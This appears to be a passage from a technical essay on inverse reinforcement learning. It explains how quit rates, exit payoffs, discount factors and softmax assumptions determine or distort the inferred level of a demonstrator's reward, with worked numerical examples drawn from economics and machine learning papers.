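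The third step returns every remaining reward, by the formula from the previous section:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)|s, a].

The coin-tosser who moves between home and office behaves the same way under different reward functions, so the rewards the observer infers for travelling depend on the two known rewards for staying put. Let λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. If the observer knows that staying has a reward of 0 in both places, then V = 0.69 + 0.9V, so V is 6.93 in both states and travelling also has a reward of 0. If the observer knows instead that staying has a reward of −0.69 at home and 0.31 at the office, the second step gives values of 0 at home and 10 at the office, and the third step recovers the rewards of the demonstrator who hates the commute.

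Kang calls the anchor a normalisation and not a restriction, because it fixes the location of the reward without limiting which behaviour the model can fit. That is fair if the goal is to explain choices, but someone trying to infer the reward level is trying to find that location, which the anchor sets by assumption.

### Quitting as the anchor

Now let the anchor be quitting, with a known exit payoff K. Quitting leads to no further choices, so Q(s, quit) is simply K, and the equation in the second step loses its last term:

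V(s) = K − λ log π(quit|s).

The quit rate in a state directly gives the value of that state, and a lower quit rate means a higher value. The third step then gives the reward of every other action, as before.

A demonstrator may rarely quit in a state even when the action taken there has a negative reward. Suppose a cleaner alternates between an easy shift and a hard one and can resign before either, with K = 0, γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. She resigns before 1% of easy shifts and 10% of hard ones, so the values before those shifts are 4.61 and 2.30. The third step then gives a reward of 2.52 for the easy shift and −1.95 for the hard one. She usually works the hard shift despite its negative reward because an easy one follows.

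With a single state that repeats, the formulas collapse into one. (This one-state formula is a derivation made here and not a published result.) Let p be the quit rate and λ = 1. The value is V = K − log p, staying has probability 1 − p, and it leads back to the same V, so

r = log(1−p) + (1−γ)(K − log p).

With p = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and K = 0, the value V is about 4.61 and the reward r is about +0.45. We can check this by computing the quit probability from r and V. Staying is worth 0.45 + 0.9 × 4.61, or about 4.60. The exponential of that is about 99, compared with 1 for quitting, so the demonstrator quits with probability 1/(99 + 1) = 0.01 at each step.

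| Quit rate p | Value V | Reward per step r |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.62 |
| 0.165 | 1.80 | about 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | +0.12 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | +0.45 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | +0.69 |

In the first row, the demonstrator quits half the time, so it is indifferent between staying and quitting, yet its reward per step is well below zero. Staying lets the demonstrator quit later, when new shocks may make quitting especially attractive, and the reward must be negative to offset the value of that option. A demonstrator with a reward of exactly zero would quit about 16.5% of the time. These numbers depend on the softmax model being right about why the demonstrator sometimes quits.

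### What the observer must already know

The most important requirement is knowing the exit payoff, K. If the observer's value for K is too high by 1, the formulas overestimate the reward by 1 − γ for every step that does not end the episode. The observer cannot detect this error from the data, because the wrong K and the shifted rewards fit the behaviour perfectly.

Magnac and Thesmar considered the case in which the reference option leads to an absorbing state, as quitting does here, and found that this adds no identifying power. The researcher still has to supply the payoffs. (The assumption has implications that can be tested against data, but it does not narrow down the utilities.) In the one-state example, a reward of −0.01 for staying and a payoff of K = −4.61 for quitting also produce a quit rate of 1%. This demonstrator slightly dislikes every step but stays because quitting is much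 worse, whereas the earlier demonstrator enjoys every step and has a neutral exit. We can tell the two apart only if we know K.

The option to quit can reduce how much the observer must know. When the anchor action keeps the task going, the observer must know its reward in every state. Using quitting as the anchor requires knowing only one payoff, provided that payoff is the same in every state.

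Quitting must also be possible in every state. Suppose the cleaner can resign before an easy shift, which she does 1% of the time, but must work the hard shift that follows. The value before an easy shift is still 4.61, but the observer can no longer determine the value before a hard shift or how the reward is divided between the two shifts. The observer can determine only that the easy shift's reward plus 0.9 times the hard shift's is about 0.86. This constrains the level, since two equal rewards would have to be about 0.46 each, but doesn't determine either shift's reward. If the observer had already found the rewards up to a constant, for instance by watching agents with different degrees of patience, one state where quitting is possible would be enough.

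The discount factor matters more than one might guess. With p = 0.01 and K = 0, the inferred reward depends on the assumed γ as follows:

- 4.60 if γ = 0, when the demonstrator ignores the future;
- 0.45 if γ = 0.9;
- 0.04 if γ = 0.99;
- −0.005 if γ = 0.999.

The sign changes at about γ = 0.998. A very patient demonstrator gains enough from keeping its options open to tolerate a slightly unpleasant step.

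Observed choices do little to narrow down these values of γ. Magnac and Thesmar cite an earlier result by the economist Charles Manski that some static model, which gives the future no weight, always fits the same choices as a dynamic one. They also show that the choices determine γ if the researcher has outside knowledge of two situations that meet two conditions. The advantage of choosing a given option once and then the reference option, over choosing the reference option twice, must be the same in both situations, and the prospects in the two situations must differ enough.

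Rust ran into this problem with real data. Assuming a linear cost function, he could reject the hypothesis that Zurcher was myopic (γ = 0) in favour of γ = 0.9999. Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, resolved some discrepancies in how researchers had processed the data and replicated Rust's estimates and tests for myopia. But Rust could not estimate γ more precisely. Changing it to 0.98 or 0.999999 barely changed the fit, because a lower discount factor and a higher replacement cost both postpone replacement. When he allowed the cost function to take any shape, γ = 0 and γ = 0.9999 fitted equally well, so the choices alone could not rule out myopia. He rejected the myopic model partly because it implied that operating costs rise implausibly fast.

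The observer must also know the temperature. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out that an unknown temperature rescales the recovered rewards but preserves their signs and their order. This is true when the anchor is worth zero. It can fail when the observer knows K in some outside unit, such as dollars, because the known part and the inferred part then scale differently. For p = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the one-state formula with a general temperature is

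r = 0.1K + 0.45λ.

If the exit payoff K is −10, the reward per step is −0.55 at λ = 1 and +0.80 at λ = 4. An observer who knows the exit payoff but doesn't know how erratic the demonstrator is therefore can't tell whether the reward per step is positive or negative.

### Perfectly rational quitting

A demonstrator that never errs and has no hidden shocks reveals only bounds on the reward. By the stay-or-quit rule, an observer who sees it stay in the one-state task learns that r is at least (1−γ)K, which is 2 for γ = 0.9 and K = 20. The reward might be 2.01 or 2,000, and watching longer doesn't narrow the range, because this demonstrator makes no mistakes that would show how much it prefers staying.

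With several states, quitting and staying yield different kinds of bounds. Suppose the demonstrator quits in state s and could also have quit one step later. Taking any action a and then quitting would have been worth r(s, a) + γK, and it preferred K. Hence

r(s, a) ≤ (1−γ)K

for every action it turned down. Staying has a weaker implication. It shows that some plan is at least as good as leaving, so that the discounted average of the rewards up to the planned exit is at least (1−γ)K. It does not show that the next step is any good, since a rational cleaner may also work a hard shift for the sake of an easy one.

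The two bounds can narrow the level to a small range if the reward changes during the episode. Suppose a fruit picker finds less fruit each hour and can leave for K = 20, again with γ = 0.9. Because the reward keeps falling, her best choice is to stay exactly as long as the next hour is worth at least 2. If she leaves after the sixth hour, that hour was worth at least 2 and the seventh would have been worth at most 2. If the observer also knows that the reward falls by 0.5 each hour, the sixth hour must have been worth between 2 and 2.5, and the observer can work out the reward for every other hour to the same accuracy.

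So an observer can infer even a perfect maximiser's reward level approximately, provided that the observer sees the maximiser switch between continuing and quitting and knows how the reward varies. But the switching point provides only one piece of information. Rust notes that in his model without shocks, the replacement mileage summarises all of Zurcher's behaviour in one number, so a researcher can use it to estimate at most one parameter of the cost function.

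### When quitting is rare

The formula V(s) = K − λ log π(quit|s) takes the logarithm of a probability that may be very small. If the true quit rate is 1% and the observer records 100 steps in the one-state task, there is a 37% chance of seeing no quits, a 37% chance of seeing one and an 18% chance of seeing two. One quit gives the correct reward estimate of +0.45, and two give +0.37. If there are no quits, the estimated quit rate is zero and the estimated reward is infinite.

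An observer who has seen no quits can still set a lower bound on the reward. A quit rate above 1% would produce 300 steps without a quit less than 5% of the time, so after such a record the reward is probably at least 0.45. After 3,000 steps without a quit, the bound rises by only 0.24, to about 0.69. The observer cannot set an upper bound as long as the demonstrator stays.

In the one-state task the error is mild because V enters the reward multiplied by 1 − γ. This is no longer true when several states have different quit rates. If chance doubles the number of quits recorded in one state, the estimate of V there falls by 0.69. The inferred rewards of the actions taken in that state fall by about as much, and the inferred reward of any step that leads there from another state rises by 0.62. A single extra resignation can therefore lower the inferred reward for one shift and raise it for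 the shift before.

Rust's main sample has 8,156 monthly observations but only 60 engine replacements, and few of its buses ran beyond 300,000 miles. Above that mileage, the estimated replacement rate for a mileage bracket could be 0 or 1 depending on whether a single bus had its engine replaced. A cubic cost function and a quadratic one fitted about equally well, but the cubic implied that the replacement rate climbs steeply at high mileage, while the quadratic implied that it falls. Rust settled the matter partly by showing the curves to Zurcher, who picked the ones that level off at 7 or 8% a month. Most people who infer rewards from recordings can't ask the demonstrator, and they won't see the problem in a smooth curve fitted to sparse data unless they look for it.

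### Methods that rely on a known payoff

Machine learning researchers adopted the anchor from economics. *Deep PQR* (Geng, Nassif and colleagues, 2020) estimates the policy, then Q and then the reward, using neural networks to handle many states. It assumes that one action, typically doing nothing, has a known reward. For a firm, this action might be staying out of a market, which brings in no profit. The paper illustrates the method with airlines deciding which markets to enter. A firm that does nothing for a month can still enter the next month, so it has not quit. Such a method therefore recovers rewards relative to a period of inaction and does not involve K.

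The middle step of this method learns only from the moments when the demonstrator took the anchor action, so it is less accurate when those are scarce. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proposes a variant that learns from all actions, and compares it with Deep PQR on simulated data where the true reward is known. With 200 recorded runs, in which only 16% of steps used the anchor, the mean squared error of the recovered reward was 2.60 for Deep PQR and 0.91 for the variant. With 2,500 runs and a more common anchor, the errors were 0.70 and 0.60. When the number of actions grew to 40, Deep PQR's error rose above 4, while the variant's stayed below 0.5.

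Much of that gain would not carry over to quitting, because the variant improves how the program solves the equation for V, and with an exit there is no equation to solve. The remaining error comes from estimating the quit rate, which requires observed quits. The paper's guarantee reflects this, since the part of the error bound that comes from estimating the policy grows with one over the square root of the smallest action probability. If that probability drops from 1% to 0.01%, this part becomes ten times as large.

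The same paper relaxes the anchor in a way that may be more useful for finding the level. The observer needs to know only the average reward over actions in each state, not the reward of any single action. In medicine, for instance, records of how patients fared under standard care could supply this average, so the level would come from measured outcomes and nobody would have to quit. In a simulation with 20 actions, a second data set recorded states and outcomes but no actions. With 5,000 runs of such data, the error was 0.21, against 0.44 for the same method with a zero-reward anchor.

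Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, train a single Q function to predict the recorded choices and to satisfy the Bellman equation (the definition of Q as reward plus discounted future value) wherever the demonstrator took the anchor action. The method needs no separate model of how actions change states, which makes very large problems manageable. On simulated versions of Rust's bus problem, it matched or outperformed existing methods. They also state that the optimal policy is the same whichever anchor value the researcher enters. Any value is therefore enough to find a reward compatible with the behaviour, but a researcher who needs the level cannot treat a good fit as evidence for the anchor value.

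*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* adds confidence intervals for quantities that depend on the reward, such as how well a different policy would have done. The intervals take the discount factor as known, set the temperature to 1, and require every action's probability to stay above some positive minimum. This last condition barely holds when the demonstrator almost never quits. The intervals account only for the uncertainty from having a limited number of recordings. If the researcher has assigned zero to an outside option that is really worth 20, the interval will be narrow but centered on the wrong value.

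## What if the value of quitting is unknown?

The formula that converts a quit rate into a reward requires the exit payoff K, but often nobody has measured it. Few records show what a firm would fetch if it closed, or how a worker would fare after resigning. The observer then has two unknowns, the reward for a step and the payoff for leaving, and can infer only one combination of them from the demonstrator's choices.

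### One number for two unknowns

As we saw with potential shaping, adding c to the reward of every step before the end changes no choice if K rises by c/(1−γ), because every Q then rises by the same amount. The two additions cancel in r − (1−γ)K, and behaviour determines only this difference. Since (1−γ)K is the exit payoff expressed as a constant reward per step, the observer learns how much better a step is than leaving, but not the value of either.

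Take again the demonstrator in a single repeating state that quits at 1% of steps, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. The one-state formula becomes

r = 0.45 + 0.1K.

With K = 0, the reward per step is +0.45 and the value V is 4.61. With K = −5, the reward is about −0.05 and V is about −0.39. In the second case, staying is worth −0.05 + 0.9 × (−0.39), or about −0.40. The exponentials of −0.40 and −5 are about 0.67 and 0.0067, so this demonstrator also quits once in a hundred steps. It finds every step slightly unpleasant but stays because quitting would be like receiving −0.5 per step forever. The reward changes sign at K ≈ −4.5.

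If K is unknown but the same everywhere, and the demonstrator can quit in every state, one free number remains. This is still a great improvement on a task without an exit, where each of the n states has a free number of its own. But the payoff may vary from state to state, as the sale price of a house varies with the market. Behaviour then fixes only

r(s, a) − K(s) + γE[K(s′)],

which is the reward up to potential shaping. All n free numbers are back, and the option to quit has told the observer nothing about the level.

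### What would separate the reward from the payoff?

Suppose the observer finds a second demonstrator with the same r and K but with γ = 0.5. If r = 0.45 and K = 0, it quits at about 24% of steps. If r = −0.05 and K = −5, it quits at about 0.7%, because an impatient agent gives a large immediate loss more weight against the small unpleasantness of later steps. The two cases are now easy to tell apart. In general, write d for the difference r − (1−γ)K that each demonstrator reveals. Subtracting one from the other gives

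K = (d₁ − d₂)/(γ₁ − γ₂).

In the second case d₁ = 0.45 and d₂ = 2.45, so K = −2/0.4 = −5.

This works only if K is a lump sum, the same for both demonstrators. A worker who leaves for another job receives a continuing stream of reward. If the stream is k per step, then K = k/(1−γ), which depends on the worker's patience, but (1−γ)K is k for everyone. An observer can therefore learn only r − k, even from both demonstrators. For example, let r = −0.05 and k = −0.5. The patient demonstrator faces an exit payoff of −5 and quits at 1% of steps, as before. The impatient one faces a payoff of −1 and quits at about 24%, exactly as it would if r were 0.45 and leaving were worth nothing. An observer who mistook the stream for a lump sum would conclude that K = 0 and that the demonstrators enjoy every step, and the data would not expose the mistake.

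Many exits combine a lump sum with a continuing reward. If a leaver receives severance pay L and then k per step, each demonstrator reveals r − k − (1−γ)L. Demonstrators with two different discount factors determine L and r − k, but not r or k separately, so we still can't tell whether either job is good. The usual convention of zero reward after the end, which Skalse and colleagues also adopt, hides this by assuming that k is zero. The step into the terminal state may still carry a lump sum.

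One might hope that danger would help, since a demonstrator who values staying should react when something threatens to end the episode. Suppose that after each decision to stay there is now a probability h of forced exit, which pays the same K. The one-state formula becomes

r − (1−γ)K = log(1−p) − (1 − γ(1−h)) log p,

where p is the rate of voluntary quitting. The left-hand side has not changed. With h = 0.1 the demonstrator who enjoys each step and the one who dislikes it both raise their quit rate from 1% to about 6.5%, and the observer is no wiser. The reason is general. At a single discount factor, a lump sum K is equivalent to an endless stream of (1−γ)K per step, so the task is an endless one in disguise, and no change in the dynamics of an endless task can expose a constant added to every reward.

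If a forced exit has a different value, K′, from the value of quitting, K, the observer can infer K′ − K from how the demonstrator reacts to the danger. For example, the observer could learn how much worse a fatal accident is than a resignation, but would have to know the value of one to find the value of the other.

It works better to offer both demonstrators a second exit with a known value of exactly 0. The demonstrator with K = 0 takes it at about 0.9% of steps, since it is worth the same as the existing exit. The demonstrator with K = −5 takes it at about 19% of steps, because it had been staying for lack of a good alternative.

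### Is it harmless to set the exit payoff to zero?

Economists disagree about how much depends on an assumed payoff, or at least describe it very differently. Kang calls this anchor a normalisation, but Kang and two co-authors call it a strong assumption in another paper. They also write that counterfactual analysis, which predicts behaviour under circumstances that did not occur, such as a new tax, is impossible with methods that recover rewards only up to changes that leave the policy unchanged. Research on firms that enter and leave markets finds that some counterfactuals depend on the assumed payoff and others do not, so both descriptions need qualification.

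Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2013), in *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit*, consider a firm that decides each period whether to be active. A researcher can estimate the firm's variable profit from prices and sales, but must infer three other quantities from its decisions: the fixed cost of operating, the cost of entering, and the scrap value, what the firm gets for its land and equipment when it closes. The scrap value corresponds to K. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki prove that the decisions do not determine the three quantities separately, and that data on competing firms do not help. Most applied studies set the scrap value to zero, and some set the fixed cost to zero instead.

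They also show what a researcher estimates when the scrap value is set to zero. The estimated entry cost equals the true entry cost minus the scrap value. The estimated fixed cost equals the true fixed cost plus the scrap value, minus the discounted scrap value expected next period. If the scrap value is a constant K, the estimated fixed cost is too high by (1−γ)K, so the estimated profit per period is r − (1−γ)K, which is the same trade-off as in the one-state example.

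### A firm that can leave its market

*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) gives a numerical example that shows how the choice affects predictions. Demand is high, medium or low, and γ = 0.95. The true fixed cost is 5.5, the entry cost is 9 and the scrap value is 10. A firm that enters pays the entry cost immediately and starts earning in the next period.

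Setting the scrap value to zero lowers the estimated profit by 0.5 in every period of operation, which is 5% of 10. Because leaving is then worth less, entering is less attractive, so the estimated entry cost must fall from 9 to −0.5 to match the observed entry rate. Setting the fixed cost to zero instead raises the estimated profit by 5.5 per period. To match the observed exits, the scrap value must then rise by 5.5/0.05 = 110, to 120, and the entry cost rises to 113.5. Firms behave identically under both of these versions and the original.

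The government could subsidise entry by paying each entrant 0.9 or by covering 10% of the entry cost. These subsidies are equal when the true cost is 9. Cheaper entry should also make firms more willing to leave, since they can return for less. The table gives the results for medium demand.

| | Outsiders that enter | Active firms that leave |
|---|---|---|
| Before the subsidy | 87.5% | 19.1% |
| True effect of either subsidy | 90.3% | 30.4% |
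| Predicted for the payment of 0.9, both estimated models | 90.3% | 30.4% |
| Predicted for the 10% subsidy, scrap value set to zero | 87.3% | 18.6% |
| Predicted for the 10% subsidy, fixed cost set to zero | 99.8% | 99.6% |

Both estimated models predict the effects of the fixed payment exactly. For the percentage subsidy, the model without a scrap value predicts changes in the wrong direction. Its entry cost is −0.5, an imaginary gain, so a 10% subsidy reduces that gain by 0.05 and acts as a tax. In the model without a fixed cost, the entry cost is 113.5, so the same subsidy is worth more than 11, and the model predicts that nearly every active firm will leave.

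The wrong sign is partly due to the numbers in the example. A firm could pay 9 to enter and collect a scrap value worth 9.5 after discounting, so it could profit from entering just to close down. With a scrap value of 5, the estimated entry cost would be 4.25, and the model would get the direction of the subsidy right but its size wrong by about half. A wrong exit payoff therefore does not always reverse a prediction, but when it does, the reversal cannot be detected from the fit to past behaviour.

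### Which predictions survive a wrong payoff?

Kalouptsidi and colleagues turn this into a general test, which a researcher can apply using only the planned change and the dynamics. Without any condition on the dynamics, the only changes to payoffs whose effects on behaviour the data determine are these, alone or in combination:

- adding amounts specified in advance, which may differ between actions and states;
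- multiplying all payoffs, including the exit payoff, by the same number;
- adding one constant to every payoff, which has no effect on behaviour.

Removing an option is also safe if the remaining options lead where they did before, but changing one option's payoff by a percentage is not safe.

Raising the one-state demonstrator's reward by 0.1 per step lowers its quit rate from 1% to about 0.4%, whether K is 0 or −5. The effect of doubling the reward, however, depends on K. If K = 0, the reward per step rises from 0.45 to 0.90 and the demonstrator almost never quits. If K = −5, the reward falls from −0.05 to −0.10 and the quit rate rises to about 1.6%.

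The same rule affects Rust's study of bus engines, which used a model to predict how often Harold Zurcher would replace engines if replacement cost more. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that if higher wages raise the whole replacement cost by 10%, the prediction depends on the convention used to fix the level of the operating costs. It would not depend on that convention if the replacement cost rose by a known amount in the model's units.

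Sometimes we want to know how well the agent does rather than what it does. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* proves that behaviour determines the difference in value between any two policies, as long as the discount factor and the dynamics don't change. In the one-state task, staying for ever is worth 4.5 more than quitting at once under either value of K. If K = 0, the two are worth 4.5 and 0, and if K = −5, they are worth −0.5 and −5. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that behaviour also determines the gain or loss from a known addition to payoffs. For other changes, the data may determine what the agent will do but not how much better off it will be.

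Kang and colleagues' statement that counterfactual analysis is impossible without an anchor is therefore too strong. But calling the anchor a normalisation encourages researchers to trust every prediction equally, even those that depend on K. The safe predictions are the same for every K, so testing them cannot reveal the level. That requires an experiment whose outcome depends on K, such as doubling the reward or offering a new exit.

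### Predictions for a changed environment

Aguirregabiria and Suzuki derive the bias caused by a wrong scrap value, K. If the error in K is the same in every state, it cancels when only the dynamics change, because the probabilities of the next state sum to 1 both before and after the change. It does not cancel if the discount factor changes. If the error varies with the state, a change in the dynamics also produces wrong predictions.

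Their example is an industry that needs land, such as hotels. The entry cost, the fixed cost and the scrap value all rise with the price of land. Suppose the average price falls by 10%. At any given price today, firms then expect lower prices later. Outsiders become less likely to enter now, because waiting makes entry cheaper, and active firms become less likely to stay, because their land will fetch less. A model with the scrap value set to zero predicts the opposite at every price. At a land price of 10, it predicts that the entry rate will rise from 5.3% to 7.3%. It has assigned the effect of land prices on the scrap value to the fixed cost, and so it treats cheaper land mainly as a saving on operating costs. (Averaged over all prices, entry really does rise, from 7.1% to 10.4%, because low prices become more common. The model predicts 15.1%.)

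Constant scrap values may be uncommon. Kalouptsidi and colleagues cite earlier work on shipping that measured scrap values from the prices of ships sold for demolition and found that the values varied dramatically from state to state.

Skalse and colleagues prove a more drastic result for rewards that may depend on the next state s′. Suppose a program learns a reward in one environment and an agent uses it in another. If we assign an arbitrary number to each action whose outcome probabilities differ between the two environments, some reward fits the demonstrations exactly as well as the true one and gives those actions the assigned numbers as their average rewards in the new environment.

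An accident that ends the episode shows how this happens. Let each decision to stay carry a 1% risk of an accident, and let the average reward for staying be 0.45. The demonstrator might receive 0.45 in either case, or it might receive 0.45 + x when nothing happens and 0.45 − 99x after an accident. The average is the same for every x, so the behaviour is too. If the risk doubles to 2%, the average becomes

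0.45 + 0.98x − 0.02 × 99x = 0.45 − x,

which can be any number, depending on x. An observer who has only seen the demonstrator at a risk of 1% cannot tell whether it is indifferent to accidents or dreads them.

The theorem relies on rewards that vary with the next state. Without them, only potential shaping remains. It can still mislead, as the land example shows, but it cannot produce arbitrary numbers. The theorem also allows rewards of any size. If the risk of an accident rises only from 1% to 1.1%, the average falls by 0.1x, so the error is large only if x is enormous. An observer who can say roughly how bad an accident could be can therefore limit the error from a small change in the environment.

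### Finding the payoff from other evidence

Rough knowledge of the exit payoff is often useful. If K lies between −5 and 5, the one-state reward lies between −0.05 and 0.95. If K is not negative, the reward is at least 0.45. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki bound firms' costs this way, for example by assuming that scrap values are never negative. In *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues extend the approach to predictions. They show that when the target is a single number, such as the average gain from a policy, the values compatible with the data form an interval, and they give a way to compute its ends.

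Aguirregabiria and Suzuki also suggest looking for a variable that helps predict the next exit payoff, has no direct effect on the fixed cost, and affects at most one of the entry cost and the scrap value. The quality of local schools might be such a variable for a hotel, since better schools raise the future price of land. If the variable's influence is strong enough, the researcher can recover the scrap value in every state up to one constant. That is enough to predict the effect of new dynamics, but the constant, and therefore the reward level, remains unknown.

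Sale prices can supply the constant K. In the one-state task V = K + 4.61, so a price that measured V, the value of the demonstrator's position, would determine K, and then r. Kalouptsidi and colleagues try this with American farmland, whose owners decide each year whether to plant crops. An earlier study had assumed that leaving land out of crops has no cost or benefit apart from its observable returns. An owner who does this can plant again later and so has not quit, but the assumption serves the same purpose as setting K to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues test the assumption by using resale prices to measure V, and they reject it. Without it, the estimated cost of replanting a field that held crops the year before rises from $722 to $1,229 per acre.

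The two sets of estimates agree on how land use would respond in the long run to a lasting change in crop returns, but they differ even on the direction of the response to a fertiliser tax that raises the cost of replanting.

Using the price data requires a further assumption, that land sells for exactly what it is worth to its owner. Kalouptsidi and colleagues justify this by assuming a market with many similar buyers and sellers. In Aguirregabiria and Suzuki's version, a single buyer bargains with a single seller, so the researcher must also know the seller's bargaining power.

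## How do wrong assumptions about the demonstrator distort the inferred level?

An observer who has measured the exit payoff K still needs a model of how the demonstrator chooses. Some details of the softmax model don't matter in an endless task but can change the sign of the inferred reward when the demonstrator can quit. This is because a softmax demonstrator values having choices, and quitting ends them.

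### The value of having a choice

With λ = 1, a state has value V = log Σ exp(Q), so a state with two options each worth 0 has a value of log 2, or about 0.69. According to Kang, V is at least the value of the best option and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of options. In the version of the model with hidden shocks, this surplus exists because the demonstrator can pick whichever option looks better at the time.

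In an endless task, the demonstrator keeps choosing no matter which actions it takes, so a modelling detail that adds the same amount to the surplus at every step is a constant shift and cancels. If the demonstrator can quit, it collects the extra amount only by staying, so the amount no longer cancels.

Because of this surplus, a demonstrator with r = 0, K = 0 and γ = 0.9 quits only about 16.5% of the time, rather than half the time. Its value V is 1.80, so staying is worth 0.9 × 1.80, or about 1.62, all of which comes from future choices.

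### Three changes to the model

Take again the demonstrator in a single repeating state that quits at 1% of steps, with K = 0, γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. The one-state formula gives r = +0.45 and V = 4.61. (The three calculations below follow from that formula and are not published results.)

The first change concerns the list of actions. Suppose the cleaner can start her shift upstairs or downstairs and does not care which. An observer may describe this as one action, "continue", or as two. With m identical ways to continue, the quit rate still gives V = 4.61, but each way now has a probability of only 0.99/m. Hence

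r = log(0.99/m) + (1−γ)V = 0.45 − log m.

For m = 2 this is about −0.24. To check, each way of continuing is worth −0.24 + 0.9 × 4.61, or about 3.90, whose exponential is about 49.5. The two ways of continuing sum to 99, against 1 for quitting, so the quit rate is 1% as before. Splitting the quitting action in two as well does not correct the estimate, which is then about −0.17, or γ log 2 below its value for m = 1. In an endless task, doubling every action would lower every inferred reward by log 2, which would not change any predictions.

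The right description depends on whether the shocks differ between floors. If one floor may be noisy on a given morning while the other is quiet, the cleaner gains from having both options, and the observer should count two options. If whatever puts her off work affects both floors equally, the observer should count one. She may divide her mornings evenly between the floors in either case.

The second change is to the average shock. A Gumbel distribution centred at zero has a mean of 0.577, and Kang moves the centre so that the mean is zero. Suppose an observer leaves the centre at zero, and the shocks arrive only while the episode lasts. The current shocks favour neither option, because staying and quitting each have one. The demonstrator gets the later shocks only if it stays, so staying is worth r + γ(4.61 + 0.577). To produce the same quit rate, r must be lower by 0.9 × 0.577, which brings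 it to about −0.07.

The third change, assuming γ = 0.99 when the demonstrator's discount factor is 0.9, lowers the estimate to +0.04. Because V does not depend on γ here, an error of Δγ in the discount factor changes the inferred reward by −Δγ × V, in this case −0.09 × 4.61. The direction depends on the sign of V. With K = −10, V is −5.39, and the same mistake raises the estimate from −0.55 to −0.06. If the single state had two actions and no exit, both actions would return to that state, and we could infer the difference between their rewards from the choices at any γ.

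All these models predict a quit rate of exactly 1%, so the observer cannot choose between them by their fit.

### Slips or hidden reasons

A demonstrator that quits by accident gets no benefit from being able to quit later. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the softmax demonstrator used so far from a Boltzmann-rational one, which applies the softmax formula to the action values of a perfect maximiser. Those values therefore contain no surplus from choice.

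In the one-state task with K = 0, such a demonstrator assigns staying a value of r/(1−γ) if r is positive. If r is negative, the value is just r, because the demonstrator expects to leave at the next step. The inferred reward is therefore (1−γ) log((1−p)/p) when the quit rate p is below one half and log((1−p)/p) when it is above. The table compares the two models at γ = 0.9.

| Quit rate p | r if the demonstrator values future choices | r if it is Boltzmann-rational |
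|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −2.29 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | −0.62 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.24 | +0.08 |
| 0.1 | +0.12 | +0.22 |
| 0.01 | +0.45 | +0.46 |

When quitting is rare, the two models nearly agree. For quit rates between 16.5% and 50%, one model implies that a step is good and the other that it is bad. The Boltzmann-rational model is also less sensitive to how the actions are listed. Counting "continue" twice at a quit rate of 1% lowers its estimate only from 0.46 to 0.39. To infer the level, an observer therefore has to decide why people sometimes quit, a psychological question that can't be settled from the quit rate.

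### The entropy bonus as a reward for survival

The same surplus causes trouble in the forward problem. To encourage exploration, many training programs give an agent a bonus for the randomness of its choices, measured by their entropy. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022) point out in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* that the agent receives this bonus only until the task ends, an effect they call reward inflation.

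The simplest demonstration from Yu and colleagues is a chain of five positions. The agent starts at the left end, loses 0.05 at every step, and can end the episode only by reaching the right end. An agent choosing uniformly at random has an entropy of about 0.7, so with an entropy bonus weighted at 0.2 it receives a bonus of about 0.14 per step. Its total reward is then 0.14 − 0.05 = 0.09 per step, so it is better off never finishing. Yu and colleagues also trained agents with soft actor-critic, a popular algorithm that adds this bonus to the reward. When the weight was fixed, the agents made hardly any progress. When the algorithm could lower the weight during training, the agents eventually succeeded every time, but they needed more practice.

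They also trained a simulated two-legged robot to walk to a distant goal. After about a million steps of training, most episodes were running to the time limit. In an example from later in the run, the robot did the splits on the ground without moving forward. By then the bonus had become very small, but the robot took a long time to unlearn the habit. The bonus can also make an agent end the episode too early, because entropy can be negative when actions come from a continuous range.

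Two remedies worked on the chain. One removes the bonus from the calculation of long-term value but still rewards randomness in the current choice, and the other subtracts the bonus's running average so that the bonus averages zero. When Yu and colleagues changed the chain so that the right end no longer ended the episode, the original method and both remedies did equally well, as expected from the arithmetic of constant shifts. All three also performed about the same on several standard walking and hopping tasks that end when the robot falls, so the problem does not arise in every task that can end early. The bonus also hurt performance in some tasks without an ending, so a changed reward level is not its only drawback.

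An observer who does not know about the bonus will see the agent refuse to finish the chain and infer that each step has a positive reward, although the engineers set it at −0.05. The opposite mistake, assuming a bonus that the demonstrator does not receive, makes the inferred reward too low.

### Which errors can the inference tolerate?

Skalse and Abate study the general case in which the observer assumes one model of behaviour and the demonstrator follows another. They call a model robust to an error if every reward the observer might infer is still equivalent to the true one. They define equivalence either as having the same optimal policies or as ranking all policies in the same order. The theorems assume finitely many states and actions, unlimited data and an environment in which every state is reachable. Robustness must also hold for every possible reward function, so a model that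 is not robust may fail only for unusual ones.

An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality recovers the right optimal policies as long as the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. When the choice is between staying and quitting, the demonstrator must stay more than half the time if and only if staying is better. The observer then learns whether a step is worth more than (1−γ)K, but not by how much. A softmax demonstrator that values future choices can violate this condition. For example, with r = −0.3 and K = 0, it stays about two thirds of the time, although a perfect maximiser would leave at once.

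Ranking all policies correctly is harder. Both softmax models are robust only to a wrong temperature, and the assumption of perfect optimality is not robust to any error. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a wrong temperature just rescales the reward, because behaviour depends only on the reward divided by the temperature. This robustness helps little in inferring the level if the observer knows K in dollars, since a wrong temperature can then reverse the sign of r, as in the earlier example with K = −10.

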